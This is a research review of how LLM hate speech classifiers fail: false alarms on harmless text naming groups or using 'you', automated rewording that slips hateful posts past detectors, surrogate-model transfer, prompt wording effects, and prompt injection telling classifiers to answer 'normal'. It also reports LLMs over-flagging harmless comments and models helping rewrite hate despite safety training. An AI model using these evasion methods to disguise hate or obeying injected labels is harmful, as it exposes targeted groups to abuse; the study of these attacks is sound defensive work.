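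A third term spread furthest because its connection to hatred became less obvious. It began on 4chan as part of a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites push unhealthy food on everyone else. Health and wellness influencers then adopted it, and many people who know little about its origin now use it as a general insult for junk food or bad television. A post containing the word can therefore be antisemitic or just a complaint about food, even when the text is identical. The suffix "-maxxing", which came from incel forums, has become so ordinary that extremists now attach it to new hateful words.

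Benzoni argues that word lists always lag behind new codes, and that software which compares meanings also fails because a successful code is too similar to normal talk about food or entertainment. His examples support the first point well, but he did not test the second, and his own results give some reason to doubt it. Only 30% to 50% of the posts his team found by keyword were relevant, but an LLM given a written definition of antisemitism then sorted them with an F1 score of 0.87. However, the keywords had already picked out the suspicious posts, so this does not show that an LLM could notice a new code by itself. Benzoni also selected his four cases, so they can't show how often codes spread in this way.

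### Flagging harmless text that names a group

A classifier that looks for implied hatred may flag text that isn't hateful. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, write that LLMs are often oversensitive to mentions of vulnerable groups, and that this causes both false alarms and missed detections.

The standard early evidence comes from Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*. They tested Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 on three datasets of implicit hate, using five styles of prompt. For each they compared precision, the share of flagged texts that were hateful, with recall, the share of hateful texts that the model flagged:

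precision = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false alarms)

recall = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + missed detections)

Recall is higher than precision exactly when a model flags more harmless texts than it misses hateful ones. Llama 2 and Mixtral had higher recall than precision with most prompts on two of the datasets, and on one of these, Mixtral's gap was 20 to 50 points. GPT-3.5's precision tended to be slightly higher than its recall. The gap is an imperfect sign of oversensitivity because it also depends on how many of the texts are hateful.

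Zhang and colleagues blame harmless texts that combine a group with a troubling subject, such as a news headline about vandals targeting the home of black women in Maryland. The models showed no such tendency on the third dataset, ToxiGen, whose harmless texts include neutral statements about a group, such as one about Muslim migration in the 19th century. This suggests that naming a group was not enough to cause a false alarm unless the text also mentioned a subject such as crime. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not test the same sentence with and without the group's name.

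Wang and Song's templates with interchangeable group names come closer to that test. Their results suggest that current models mostly no longer have the simplest version of this problem, at least on short English sentences, apart from false alarms over reclaimed slurs.

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o on tens of thousands of comments that people had judged harmless. About half of the comments it wrongly flagged contained no offensive words, which points to a cause other than rude vocabulary. GPT-3.5 even flagged the comment "Yes you are." Comments with offensive words were still much more likely to be wrongly flagged, since they made up about half of GPT-4o's false alarms but were outnumbered more than five to one.

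To find out what the models associated with such comments, the researchers took short ones that three LLMs had wrongly flagged and asked each model to imagine who would write them and in what situation. They measured whether the imagined scene was closer than the comment to topics such as politics, health or race, and did the same for comments that the model had correctly left unflagged. Debate, conspiracy and politics stood out for the wrongly flagged comments, but race did not. The imagined scenes were, if anything, slightly less related to race than the comments were.

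This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, since very short comments seldom name a group. It suggests that a model can also raise a false alarm by treating a remark with no context as part of an argument. The imagined scenes came after the verdicts and may not reflect how the models reached them, so Wang and colleagues treat them only as clues. But the false alarm rate changed when the researchers added an opening that suggested a topic, so the topic did affect the verdicts. If a platform gives the classifier information about where a comment appeared, the same comment could therefore pass under a recipe and be flagged under a political video.

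## Can software find the rewording that a classifier misses?

Software can keep rewording a hateful post until a classifier misses it, much faster than a person can. Against older detectors, it nearly always finds a version that gets through. In a broad test of recent LLMs on Chinese posts, it got abusive content past the most resistant models about half the time. Many published success rates are too high, though, because rewording often removes the hatred along with the words that revealed it.

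### How automated search works

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024), in *TaeBench*, break automated search into four parts. The goal is a text that the detector labels normal even though it flagged the original. A set of permitted changes, such as swapping a word for a synonym, determines what the software may try, and a search strategy determines what it tries next. Constraints rule out changes that would spoil the grammar or the meaning. If F(x) is the detector's label for a post x, and x′ is the altered post, the software looks for an x′ such that

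F(x) = hateful, F(x′) = normal, and x′ means roughly the same as x.

Software can search for such a rewording by changing the text one step at a time and keeping each change that lowers the classifier's score and preserves the meaning. It repeats this until the label flips or it runs out of tries.

The hardest condition to enforce is that the rewording must keep the original meaning. Software usually checks this with a similarity score, which can be high even for a sentence and its opposite. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a complaint that "incompetent idiots" run a city became a remark that "capable geeks" run it, and the detector correctly labelled the new version normal.

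Zhu and colleagues ran 25 versions of such a search and collected about 937,000 altered texts, nearly half of them duplicates. People who checked a sample of 200 judged 89% still toxic and 80% plausibly written by a person. Automatic filters then discarded almost three-quarters of the collection, which raised the toxic share to 94%.

### Internals, scores or labels

The speed of a search depends on how much of the detector the attacker can see. With access to the model's internals, software can calculate how sensitive the score is to each word and start with the words that matter most. With access to scores alone, it has to find those words by trial, but it can still measure progress. If a change lowers a post's score from 0.93 to 0.88, the label stays the same, but the lower score shows that the change helped. With labels only, the same change would appear to have no effect. People posting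 on a social network usually see even less, since they may not know whether software or a person removed the post.

LLM classifiers may also give less useful scores. Liu and colleagues found that a model's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 when it reasons before answering. This is a problem for platforms, but it should hinder attackers too, because a score that stays at 0.99 until it suddenly drops to 0.02 gives them little more information than the label.

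An attacker who cannot see inside a detector can train a copy on its labels. If the copy and the detector agree on many different posts, the copy has probably learned to rely on many of the same words and patterns, so a rewording that fools the copy may also fool the detector. The attacker can then use the copy to search for a rewording and send the platform only the finished post.

Rewordings that fool one model can also fool another, even if nobody tried to make the two alike. Researchers call this transfer. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to models learning similar boundaries between toxic and normal text from similar data. They searched for rewordings that fooled three small BERT-type models, then gave the filtered results to other systems. OpenAI's moderation service missed 22% of the altered Wikipedia comments and 36% of the altered tweets. Llama Guard missed 77% and 67%, while a filter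 built on GPT-3.5 missed 9% and 7%.

The GPT-3.5 filter had by far the lowest miss rate, but it also wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless comments and 50% of the harmless tweets that the researchers had altered to look toxic. Llama Guard wrongly flagged only about 3% of each. The GPT-3.5 filter's low miss rate may therefore come more from a tendency to flag text than from a better ability to interpret altered text. The miss rates also include texts that the systems would have missed unaltered.

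### HateBench and its simulated campaigns

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known study of automated rewriting against hate speech detectors, *HateBench*. They asked six LLMs for kind, neutral and hostile remarks about 34 groups, both directly and with jailbreak prompts. After discarding refusals, they labelled the remaining 7,838 texts by hand and found 3,641 hateful. Eight detectors then classified the texts, with F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.86.

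The detectors did worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from the older GPT-3.5. F1 scores fell from 0.88 to 0.62 for Perspective and from 0.91 to 0.66 for OpenAI's moderation service, but barely changed for TweetHate, a detector based on RoBERTa. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors are less effective on text from newer LLMs.

Perspective's trouble with GPT-4's texts seems to have come from friendly swearing rather than better-disguised hatred. It correctly classified only 46% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts, 53% of which contained swearing. The study's F1 score averages the results for hateful and normal texts, so a detector with that many false alarms would score only about 0.63 even if it caught every hateful text. Perspective scored 0.62, which implies that it missed fewer than ten of GPT-4's 321 hateful texts.

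To simulate hate campaigns, Shen and colleagues took 120 hateful texts that Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate had all flagged. Software with access to the detectors' scores then altered the texts in several ways, and people checked up to 30 results for each method and detector. The ranges in the table cover the three detectors.

| What the software changed | Texts that the detector then labelled normal | Checked texts that were still hateful |
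|---|---|---|
| Characters | 73–78% | 76–88% |
| Words (the most successful method) | 97–98% | 73–93% |
| Words, except those naming the group | 85–96% | 95–100% |
| The whole sentence | 82–94% | 35–44% |

The paper's headline success rate of about 97% comes from the second row, but some of those texts no longer targeted the group because the software often replaced its name. When the researchers stopped the software from changing the name, the success rate fell, but the share of texts that both evaded the classifier and stayed hateful seems to have risen. For Perspective, multiplying the two rates gives about 71% when the name could change and 81% when it couldn't. These estimates are rough because the checked samples were small. Rewriting whole sentences was much less effective than it appears, since most of the rewritten sentences were no longer hateful.

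The most successful method needed about 200 to 330 submissions per text, which would be hard to hide on a real platform. To avoid this, Shen and colleagues trained copies of the three detectors and ran the search on those instead. The copies agreed with the originals on 93% to 96% of test texts, but only 21% to 50% of the reworded texts got past the real detector. The copies evidently made different mistakes from the originals on altered text.

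Rewording against a copy also seems to work better when the copy is the same type of model as the original. TweetHate is a RoBERTa model, and half of the texts reworded against a RoBERTa copy of it got past the original, compared with 21% for a BERT copy. An attacker with a copy submits each finished text to the original only once, but training the copy takes thousands of the original's answers.

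### What happened when another team repeated the study

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* repeated these experiments in 2026. With the same 120 texts, most success rates against Perspective and TweetHate were within one percentage point of the originals.

The team also found that, for OpenAI's service, Shen and colleagues had mistakenly used a much lower threshold to select texts than to judge whether an attack had worked. As a result, six of the 120 texts counted as successes before anyone had altered them. On a new random sample from the same collection, success rates against Perspective and TweetHate were about 6 points lower on average. The threshold error affected only OpenAI's service, so it can't directly explain this drop. Texts that were borderline for one detector may also have been easier to get past the others, and with only 120 texts, chance could account for part of the difference.

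OpenAI had meanwhile released a newer moderation model. On the original texts, replacing words other than the group's name worked 83% of the time against the new model, compared with 96% against the old one. The unrestricted method still worked 99% of the time, but it often changed the group's name, so the new model may have correctly passed some of those texts. Even changing characters alone got two-thirds of the new sample past the new model. The newer model is harder to evade, but it would not stop a persistent attacker who can see its scores.

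The team also asked nine LLMs for new texts, using the original prompts and jailbreaks. GPT-4, which had produced 321 hateful texts for the first study, now produced none, and nor did GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, two newer OpenAI models added for this test, produce any. These three models apparently resist both old jailbreaks, but the result does not show how they would respond to new ones. One of the two jailbreaks still worked on GPT-3.5, which produced 455 hateful texts. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the third added model, produced the most, 1,253.

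According to the repetition, detectors still perform worse on text from newer models such as GPT-5. But it had no hateful texts from GPT-5-nano, so its results for that model can only concern false alarms. They can't show whether hate speech from a newer model is harder to detect, which leaves one of HateBench's main questions open.

### LLMs that do the rewriting

The searches in HateBench mostly replaced characters or words by fixed rules, whereas an LLM can restructure a whole sentence and use the detector's response to adjust its next attempt.

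In *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Struppek, Le and colleagues (2024) had three open models repeatedly rewrite 643 hateful tweets about immigrants and women, guided by a BERT classifier's scores. Mistral-7B got 75% of the tweets past the classifier, Mixtral 91% and OpenChat 97%. But OpenChat sometimes rewrote whole sentences and reversed their meaning. When the researchers limited how many characters it could change at each step, its success rate fell to 45%.

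The study measured how far each tweet had changed by counting edited characters, which is a poor guide to changes in meaning. Adding three characters turns "Valdorians are thieves" into its opposite, "Valdorians aren't thieves". The study is now mainly of historical interest because it targeted an older kind of detector and used small models from 2023 to rewrite the tweets.

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked LLM classifiers instead, using software that had access only to the labels. One LLM explained why the classifier had flagged a post, others planned and wrote a new version, and another checked whether the new version kept the meaning. If an attempt failed, the system tried again with that feedback, for up to eight rounds. It succeeded on 97% of hateful or offensive posts when GPT-4o was both rewriter and classifier, and on 99% when Llama-3-70B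 was both. With GPT-4o rewriting and Llama classifying, the figure was 93%. The percentages imply that each test used only about 90 posts, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

An earlier method gave an LLM fixed instructions, such as adding typos or swapping synonyms. It succeeded on about 1% of the posts against Llama and none against GPT-4o. Crude changes that fool a BERT classifier may therefore have little effect on an LLM, at least on English posts like these. Wang and colleagues' tests with altered Chinese characters found a larger effect on newer models, so this may not hold in every language.

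The 97% and 99% figures are probably far too high as measures of how much hatred gets through. Sultana and colleagues used an LLM to check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and in their spam experiments the Llama checker gave high similarity scores to short fragments of the original messages. When they looked at the rewritten hateful posts, they found them less aggressive and often offensive only in certain contexts, but they did not report how many were still hateful. The problem is worse because the dataset also includes posts that are offensive but not hateful. If a post is offensive only because of a swear word, removing the word makes "normal" the correct label.

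The evidence on transfer is even weaker. Every successful rewrite of a hateful post also got past a second detector, but that detector dates from 2017, and Sultana and colleagues don't say how many of the original posts it had caught. If it missed most of them, the transfer rate would be high even if the rewording made no difference.

### The closest test of current models

Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, provide better evidence on recent LLM classifiers. They started with 5,002 Chinese posts that had got past platforms' moderation until users reported them, and sorted them into 229 groups with similar meanings and disguises. An LLM then looked for a rewriting strategy that worked on a whole group, revising it over 12 rounds. For a group of n posts, each strategy received the score

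score = (1/n) Σ b·c,

where b is 1 if the classifier lets the rewritten post through and 0 if it doesn't, and c runs from 0 to 1 and measures how recognisable the original harmful intent still is. The system kept a new strategy only if it raised this score. Removing the harm from a post therefore gained nothing, because c would fall towards zero.

The success rates below count only posts that got through with c at 0.5 or higher.

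| Classifier | Abusive content | All five kinds of content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 73% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71% | 86% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73% | 85% |
| GLM 5.1 | 79% | 89% |

Abusive content is the category closest to hate speech, and its average was 63%. The overall average of 80%, which the paper emphasises, also includes advertising, gambling and fraud, pornography, and spam. Even 63% is high, especially since a strategy that works on a whole group of posts could be reused on new ones.

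An LLM also judged intent in this study, but people checked a sample of the posts that got past the classifier. They agreed with about 84% of the LLM's judgments that a post was still harmful. Jian and colleagues nevertheless consider their success rates conservative, because the LLM underestimated harm more often than it overestimated it.

The success rates do not isolate the effect of the search, because they include any posts that a classifier would have missed before rewriting, and the original posts already contained disguises that had worked on a real platform. The search clearly helped, though, since success rose quickly in the first few rounds before levelling off. The study did not measure false alarms, so GPT-5.5's rate on abusive content could be low partly because it flags more of everything.

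These results suggest that LLM classifiers share the basic weakness of older detectors, though attacks succeed at different rates. Software with access to an older detector's scores can get nearly any text past it by replacing words, typically after hundreds of submissions. Recent LLMs seem less vulnerable to crude changes, but a rewriter that adapts to their responses can get many posts through in about a dozen rounds.

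### Do refusals get in the way?

A safety-trained LLM may refuse to help disguise hate speech. GPT-4 and Llama 2 refused in Struppek and colleagues' experiment, so the researchers used other models. But a year later, GPT-4o did the rewriting for Sultana and colleagues. The success rate was 97%, so refusals can't have blocked more than a few posts.

Attackers can also choose a model that refuses less. Jian and colleagues picked DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as their rewriter partly because it was less cautious than the leading models, and it completed most of the steps. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* found that one model refused about a third of requests to make hateful posts inoffensive, while another refused only 3%. Among the languages tested, refusals were least common in Chinese. Models would presumably refuse requests to disguise hatred more often than these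 harmless ones, but the variation means attackers can try other models or languages. They could also train an open model for the purpose, as Kang and colleagues did with CITA.

Safety training may hinder rewording more by softening the text than by causing refusals. Sultana and colleagues note that LLMs often neutralise hateful intent when they paraphrase, which fits the milder posts their own system produced. An author who wants to insult Valdorians gains little from a rewrite that passes the classifier because the insult is gone. It is unclear how often current models soften posts this way, because neither Sultana and colleagues nor Jian and colleagues had people compare the hostility of each post before and after rewriting.

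## How much does the verdict depend on the classifier's own instructions?

Changing the classifier's prompt can change the verdict on a post, even if the post stays the same. The prompt usually contains a definition of hate speech and a list of permitted labels. It may also include example posts, a request for reasons, or a persona such as a community moderator. Whoever writes the prompt also chooses the language of the instructions and the scale of the answer.

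A classifier's verdict should sometimes change when its instructions change. Suppose one platform bans insults based on nationality and another bans only calls for violence. "Valdorians are all thieves" breaks the first platform's rule but not the second's, so a good classifier should label it differently for each platform. But if a platform keeps its rule and only rephrases the question, the label should stay the same. A study that counts changed verdicts without separating these cases cannot show whether the model is following the policy or reacting to the wording.

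### Adding a definition

Roy and colleagues gave three models the same posts with different prompts. The plainest prompt listed the permitted labels. Others added definitions of those labels, named the group that the post targeted, or did both. The study scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Roy and colleagues used macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each label. A detector that flagged every text in HateCheck would be right 69% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.41, because it would score 0.81 on the hateful label and 0 on the normal one.

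The table shows the results on HateXplain, with the change relative to the plain prompt in brackets.

| Model | Plain prompt | With definitions | With the targeted group named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.49 (+26%) | 0.52 (+33%) |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.45 | 0.37 (−18%) | 0.57 (+27%) |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.59 | 0.47 (−20%) | 0.55 (−7%) |

On ToxicSpans, definitions had the opposite effect, lowering GPT-3.5's score and raising the other two models' scores. On the implicit hate dataset, definitions slightly improved all three models. They also changed the mistake GPT-3.5 often made on HateXplain, from labelling offensive posts as hate speech to labelling hate speech as merely offensive.

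Naming the targeted group in the prompt helped both GPT models, but a platform would first have to identify the group. In the implicit hate dataset, the prompt also listed the group as "none" for every harmless post, which nearly revealed the label. The paper's significance test gave a p-value of 0.99 for text-davinci-003's gain on HateXplain, which would mean no evidence of improvement. That is strange for such a large gain, so the test may not have suited the data.

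Combining aids mostly did not help. With both the group and the definitions in the prompt, text-davinci-003 scored 0.53, less than with the group alone. The exception was Flan-T5, which scored 0.62 with both, even though each alone had lowered its score. It is hard to see how the content of the definitions could explain this difference.

Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tested definitions on somewhat newer but still small models. Bateni (2026), in *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, ran three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on HateCheck. The prompt contained either no definition, HateCheck's own definition, or a structured version with criteria such as the target group and the possible consequences. Bateni tested each option with four ways of choosing examples, one of which was to give none.

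That gives 24 comparisons between a prompt with a definition and the same prompt without one. The definition significantly raised macro F1 in two, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in the other 11. Both gains, of 7 to 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, came from the smallest model when it was given no examples. The losses were at most 4.2 points. Bateni notes that Melis and colleagues' two larger models also did best on HateCheck without a definition.

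This is a weak argument for leaving out a platform's policy. HateCheck consists of clear cases, which a model can classify with little help from a definition if it already applies an ordinary one or was trained on the texts. A definition should matter more when a policy departs from ordinary usage, but Bateni did not test that.

### Seven definitions, two models

*What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026) compared seven definitions of hate speech on HateCheck, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. The table shows five of them.

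| Definition | Llama 3: missed detections | Llama 3: false alarms | Qwen 2.5: missed detections | Qwen 2.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: explicit abuse of a protected group | 3% | 43% | 5% | 31% |
| Restrictive: explicit endorsement of harm, exclusion or a negative judgement | 7% | 36% | 7% | 23% |
| Based on Meta's policy | 3% | 39% | 4% | 29% |
| Based on Reddit's policy | 6% | 32% | 3% | 28% |
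| Based on Croatian criminal law | 2% | 47% | 18% | 21% |

Llama 3's false alarm rate ranged from 32% to 47% across the seven definitions, while its accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would therefore miss the effect of the wording.

The Croatian definition covers public incitement to violence or hatred. Compared with the basic definition, it cut the share of all texts that Qwen flagged from 75% to 63%, but raised Llama 3's share from 80% to 82%. Dragomir kept HateCheck's original labels for every definition, so some of Qwen's extra "missed detections" may be correct under the Croatian definition, since a sentence that expresses contempt for a group does not necessarily incite anyone. Llama 3's increase is harder to justify, because a definition limited to incitement should not lead a model to flag more texts.

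Qwen was right about 74% of the texts under every definition and wrong about 6% under every definition. For the other 20%, its verdict depended on which definition it received. Some of those changes were probably legitimate and some were not. Dragomir did not test paraphrases of a single definition, which would have helped separate the two.

### Errors that better instructions did not fix

Most of the texts that Qwen and Llama 3 always got wrong condemned hate speech while quoting or mentioning it (135 of 228 for Qwen and 195 of 355 for Llama 3). Under the basic definition, Llama 3 correctly labelled only 3% of the texts that quote hate speech to condemn it as not hateful. The restrictive definition raised this figure only to 22%, even though it explicitly excludes references to hate speech. The definition based on Reddit's policy did best, at 34%. The Valdorian mother who quotes an insult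 to complain about it would probably have her post removed under any of these definitions.

A better model can help more than a better definition. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the current models in Wang and Song's study, wrongly flagged only 16% of such texts.

Current models still make persistent errors, though. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compares LLM labels with crowd workers' labels on 1.25 million news comments from the Civil Comments collection. The labels are for toxicity, which is broader than hate speech and includes rudeness. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of "you" and related words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these groups, respectively.

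Haiku's labels made replies deeper in a thread look more toxic because people address each other more often there. The crowd's labels showed toxicity falling slightly with depth. Yue added an instruction that addressing someone directly is not toxic in itself. Haiku then flagged 20.4% of comments instead of 22.2%, but the false rise in toxicity with depth grew. The instruction apparently made Haiku less likely to flag comments overall without correcting its tendency to treat direct address as toxic.

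### Adding examples

Examples helped Bateni's models more than definitions did. Averaged over models and definitions, macro F1 was 80.7 without examples, 81.4 with eight random examples, 81.9 with eight chosen for variety, and 90.0 when software picked the eight most similar to the text being classified. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In the best set-up, a Llama model wrongly flagged 8% of the normal texts, compared with an average of 32% across all set-ups, while missed detections stayed at about 4%.

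The 90.0 probably overstates performance on real posts, because HateCheck's texts come from templates and the software drew its examples from the same collection. For "I hate Valdorians", the software might find "I despise Valdorians" labelled as hateful and "I don't hate Valdorians" labelled as normal. For a new post on a real platform, there will often be no labelled example this similar.

Results on real posts are less consistent. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) tested four small multilingual models in eight languages other than English. On German posts, Llama 3.1 reached a macro F1 of 78 with the best prompt that included examples and 50 with the best prompt that did not include them. On French posts, the scores were 52 and 55, so examples seem to have slightly lowered performance.

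Adding more examples to the prompt can also make a model flag more comments. Haiku flagged 22.2% of comments without examples, 22.8% with eight and 26.3% with sixteen. In both of Yue's sets, half the examples were toxic. Toxic comments are much rarer in the data, so the examples could have led Haiku to expect too many, but that doesn't explain why the second eight had so much more effect than the first.

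### Reasons, personas and languages

Asking models for reasons had mixed results. When Roy and colleagues asked for the offending words along with the label, GPT-3.5's score on HateXplain rose from 0.39 to 0.48, but text-davinci-003's fell from 0.45 to 0.41 and Flan-T5's from 0.59 to 0.53. In Yue's study, letting Haiku reason at length before answering raised its flag rate from 22.2% to 24.0% and slightly lowered its agreement with the crowd.

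Ghorbanpour and colleagues also tried personas, step-by-step reasoning, cultural cues and an instruction to translate the post before classifying it. The best style varied by language, and often between two models in the same language. Without examples in the prompt, Llama did best on Portuguese and German posts with the moderator persona, and on Hindi and French posts with step-by-step reasoning. Qwen did best on Spanish and Turkish posts when it translated them first.

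These rankings are less certain than they look, because the study highlights the best-scoring prompt for each model and language, and a prompt can score highest partly by luck. If ten prompts were equally good and each score had an independent random error of about one point, the top prompt would on average appear about 1.5 points better than it was. Anyone who chooses a prompt this way should test it on posts that weren't used to choose it.

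The language of the instructions can have a much larger effect. GPT-4o missed far more of Yang, Cui and colleagues' altered Chinese posts when the instructions were in English than when they were in Chinese. The posts and the intended task were the same, so the model's verdicts were unstable, although the two sets of instructions may not have been exactly equivalent for the model.

### Rephrasing the question and changing the scale

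In the main prompt, Yue asked Haiku to choose one of four answers, from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and counted the two most toxic answers as flags. In a test on 88,951 comments, Haiku flagged 22.5% with this prompt, 20.6% with a yes-or-no question and 20.1% with a reworded prompt that reversed the scale. The reworded prompt also changed Haiku's role from content moderator to research annotator, so the reversed scale may not have lowered the figure.

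Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. When Yue repeated the main prompt on a sample of about 60,000 comments, 2.4% of the verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out and the flag rate stayed at 22.3%. The reworded prompt lowered the flag rate by 2.4 points, so its effect was not just this kind of noise. At least 2.4% of the verdicts must have changed under the new wording, and the true share could be much higher if many changes cancelled out. A better measure of instability would be the number of verdicts that change between two paraphrases, minus the number that change when the same prompt runs twice.

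A two-point shift is small compared with the differences between models. With the same four-answer prompt, Haiku flagged 22% of comments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B flagged 57%. The crowd labelled only 7.6% as toxic. Switching models while keeping the same prompt could therefore affect far more posts than a careful rewording would.

The answer scale also limits which thresholds a platform can choose. If Yue had counted only "very toxic" as a flag, Haiku would have flagged 0.9% of comments instead of 22.3%, with no option in between. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100, Yue could set the threshold to flag 7.5%, close to the crowd's rate. Agreement with the crowd, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.24 to 0.31. The definition of toxicity also changed slightly, so the new scale may not account for the whole increase.

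Changing the concept in the question had a much larger effect than rephrasing it. On a set of Reddit conversations, Haiku flagged 47.6% of posts when asked about toxicity and 14.8% when asked about hate speech. Much of this difference is legitimate, since an insult can be toxic without being hate speech. But someone who treated the two words as synonyms and asked about toxicity would count more than three times as many posts as hateful.

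### One text under 29 versions of platform rules

Platforms change their rules too, as Meta did when it allowed more posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. *Would it stay up?*, a page by Karg on the website Platform Rules on Hate, shows visitors how such changes affect the verdict on a single text. Visitors pick a test statement or type their own, and CoPE, a model the company Zentropi built to apply written policies, judges it under 29 versions of nine platforms' rules since 2022. The results show how one model applies the written rules, not what the platforms remove.

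Karg counts a version of a rule as new only if it changes what the rule prohibits or allows, and attributes any change of verdict to the change in the rule. This is a sensible way to look for legitimate variation, but it doesn't compare different wordings of the same rule, which would reveal instability. If CoPE's verdict can also change when a platform only rephrases a rule, some of the changes attributed to new rules may be due to new wording. The page partly allows for this by marking verdicts with confidence below 65% as borderline.

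CoPE is more confident in some of its other mistakes. Snapchat's short rule bans content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" on grounds that include religion and immigration status. Under three versions of this rule, CoPE would remove a statement criticising immigration policy that Karg had written as an example of acceptable speech. Its confidence in its mistakes on Snapchat's rules reached 79%. Under TikTok's 2023 rule, it made the same mistake with 73% confidence. Karg's explanation is that such short rules do little to help a model tell criticism of a policy from an attack on people.

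CoPE's verdicts also shifted when it was asked about two moderation outcomes at once. Karg therefore asks separately about each outcome a platform can choose, such as removing a post, limiting its reach or adding a label.

A rule can also be so vague that nobody can say whether a changed verdict is legitimate. Stanford's *Comparing Platform Hate Speech Policies* describes a Reddit rule that did not protect groups "who are in the majority" but gave little guidance on which groups those were. Women are a majority in most countries but also a traditional target of abuse. Two classifiers could follow the rule and still reach opposite verdicts on an insult to women, and a clearer rule could resolve that disagreement when a better model would not.

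### Choosing a prompt to get a desired result

Someone who controls the prompt can influence thousands of verdicts without editing any posts. A platform that wanted to remove less could give Qwen the definition based on Croatian law. That definition sounds more rigorous than the one based on Reddit's policy, but Qwen missed 18% of HateCheck's hateful texts when using it, compared with 3% when using the Reddit one. An advocacy group that wanted a site to look hateful could ask about toxicity and report the result as hate speech. A company selling a classifier could try dozens of prompts on a public test and publish the best score. None of them would have to falsify a label, and each could defend its prompt as reasonable.

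The same thing can happen by accident. A researcher who keeps adjusting a prompt until the results look plausible may end up with one that confirms what they expected. Outsiders can detect this only if they have the full prompt, the model version and the threshold, and can test the same posts with other reasonable wordings. A user or reviewer who cannot edit the prompt may get a similar effect by supplying new criteria when they dispute a verdict.

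Choosing the prompt that agrees best with human labels is safer than choosing one by its result, but it can still introduce a bias. Of the four prompts in Yue's study, the one with eight examples agreed best with the crowd, raising Cohen's kappa from 0.25 to 0.27. It also made toxicity appear to rise faster in deeper replies, by 1.4 points per level instead of 1.1, while the crowd's labels showed a slight fall. A researcher who chose this prompt for its overall agreement would have got a worse answer about whether arguments escalate.

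## Can a post or a reviewer argue the classifier out of a correct verdict?

Both can, though some models are much less susceptible than others. In one test, text added to hateful or offensive posts reversed all of Llama-3-70B's correct verdicts but only 2% of GPT-4o's. In a 2026 study, false objections from a supposed reviewer lowered every model's accuracy, in some cases to far below chance.

### Why a model can mistake a post for an instruction

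An LLM classifier receives its instructions and the post as a single sequence of tokens, so a command inside the post can look much like one from the developer. Prompt injection exploits this. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines it in terms of two tasks. The developer's task combines an instruction, such as to label a post, with the post itself. An attacker who controls only the post alters it so that the model carries out a second task, which the attacker chose. In moderation, that task might be to label a different, harmless sentence or just to write "normal".

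Some safety classifiers sometimes answer a text as if it were a request instead of classifying it, even when nobody is attacking them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%.

Unlike rewording, injection leaves the insult in place and adds text that competes with the model's instructions. It is also cheaper, because an author can paste the same passage under any post, while the rewriting system that Sultana and colleagues built spent about 7 cents per text on GPT-4o. But the author has to guess what question the platform asks the model, and anyone who reads the post can see the added text. Injection results are also easier to interpret because the insult is still there, so "normal" is still the wrong label, which is often not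 true after rewording.

If an injection has to name the right label, a platform could try renaming its labels. *Semantics as a Shield* (Li and Shan, 2025) tested this on film reviews by replacing "positive" and "negative" with pairs such as "good" and "bad" or "cat" and "dog", while the injected text still named the original label. Pairs related in meaning to the original labels did better than the other pairs in all nine model set-ups, but they beat the original labels in only three.

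### How often injected text changes the label

Few studies have measured prompt injection against hate speech classifiers. In 2023, Liu, Jia and colleagues included hate speech detection as one of seven tasks. They added a normal text to each hateful one, along with an instruction to classify the normal text instead. GPT-4 returned the label the attacker wanted in 72 of 100 trials. It would probably have mislabeled some of those texts anyway, since its accuracy without an attack was 79%.

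Sultana and colleagues later tried a version of the same attack on two newer models. With Llama-3-70B, it succeeded on 100% of the hateful or offensive posts and 44% of the toxic comments. With GPT-4o, it succeeded on only 2% of the posts and none of the comments, while their own rewording method worked on 75% of the comments. The tests were small, so the 2% represents only two posts.

Sultana and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models handle instructions. They write that Llama treats the developer's and the user's text as one stream, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give the developer's instructions priority. They did not test this explanation, and it does not explain why Llama resisted more than half of the injections into toxic comments. But it fits the earlier result from Liu, Jia and colleagues, who also put their instructions and the post in separate fields and found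 that GPT-4 still followed most of the injections. Separate fields may help only if the model has learned to treat them differently.

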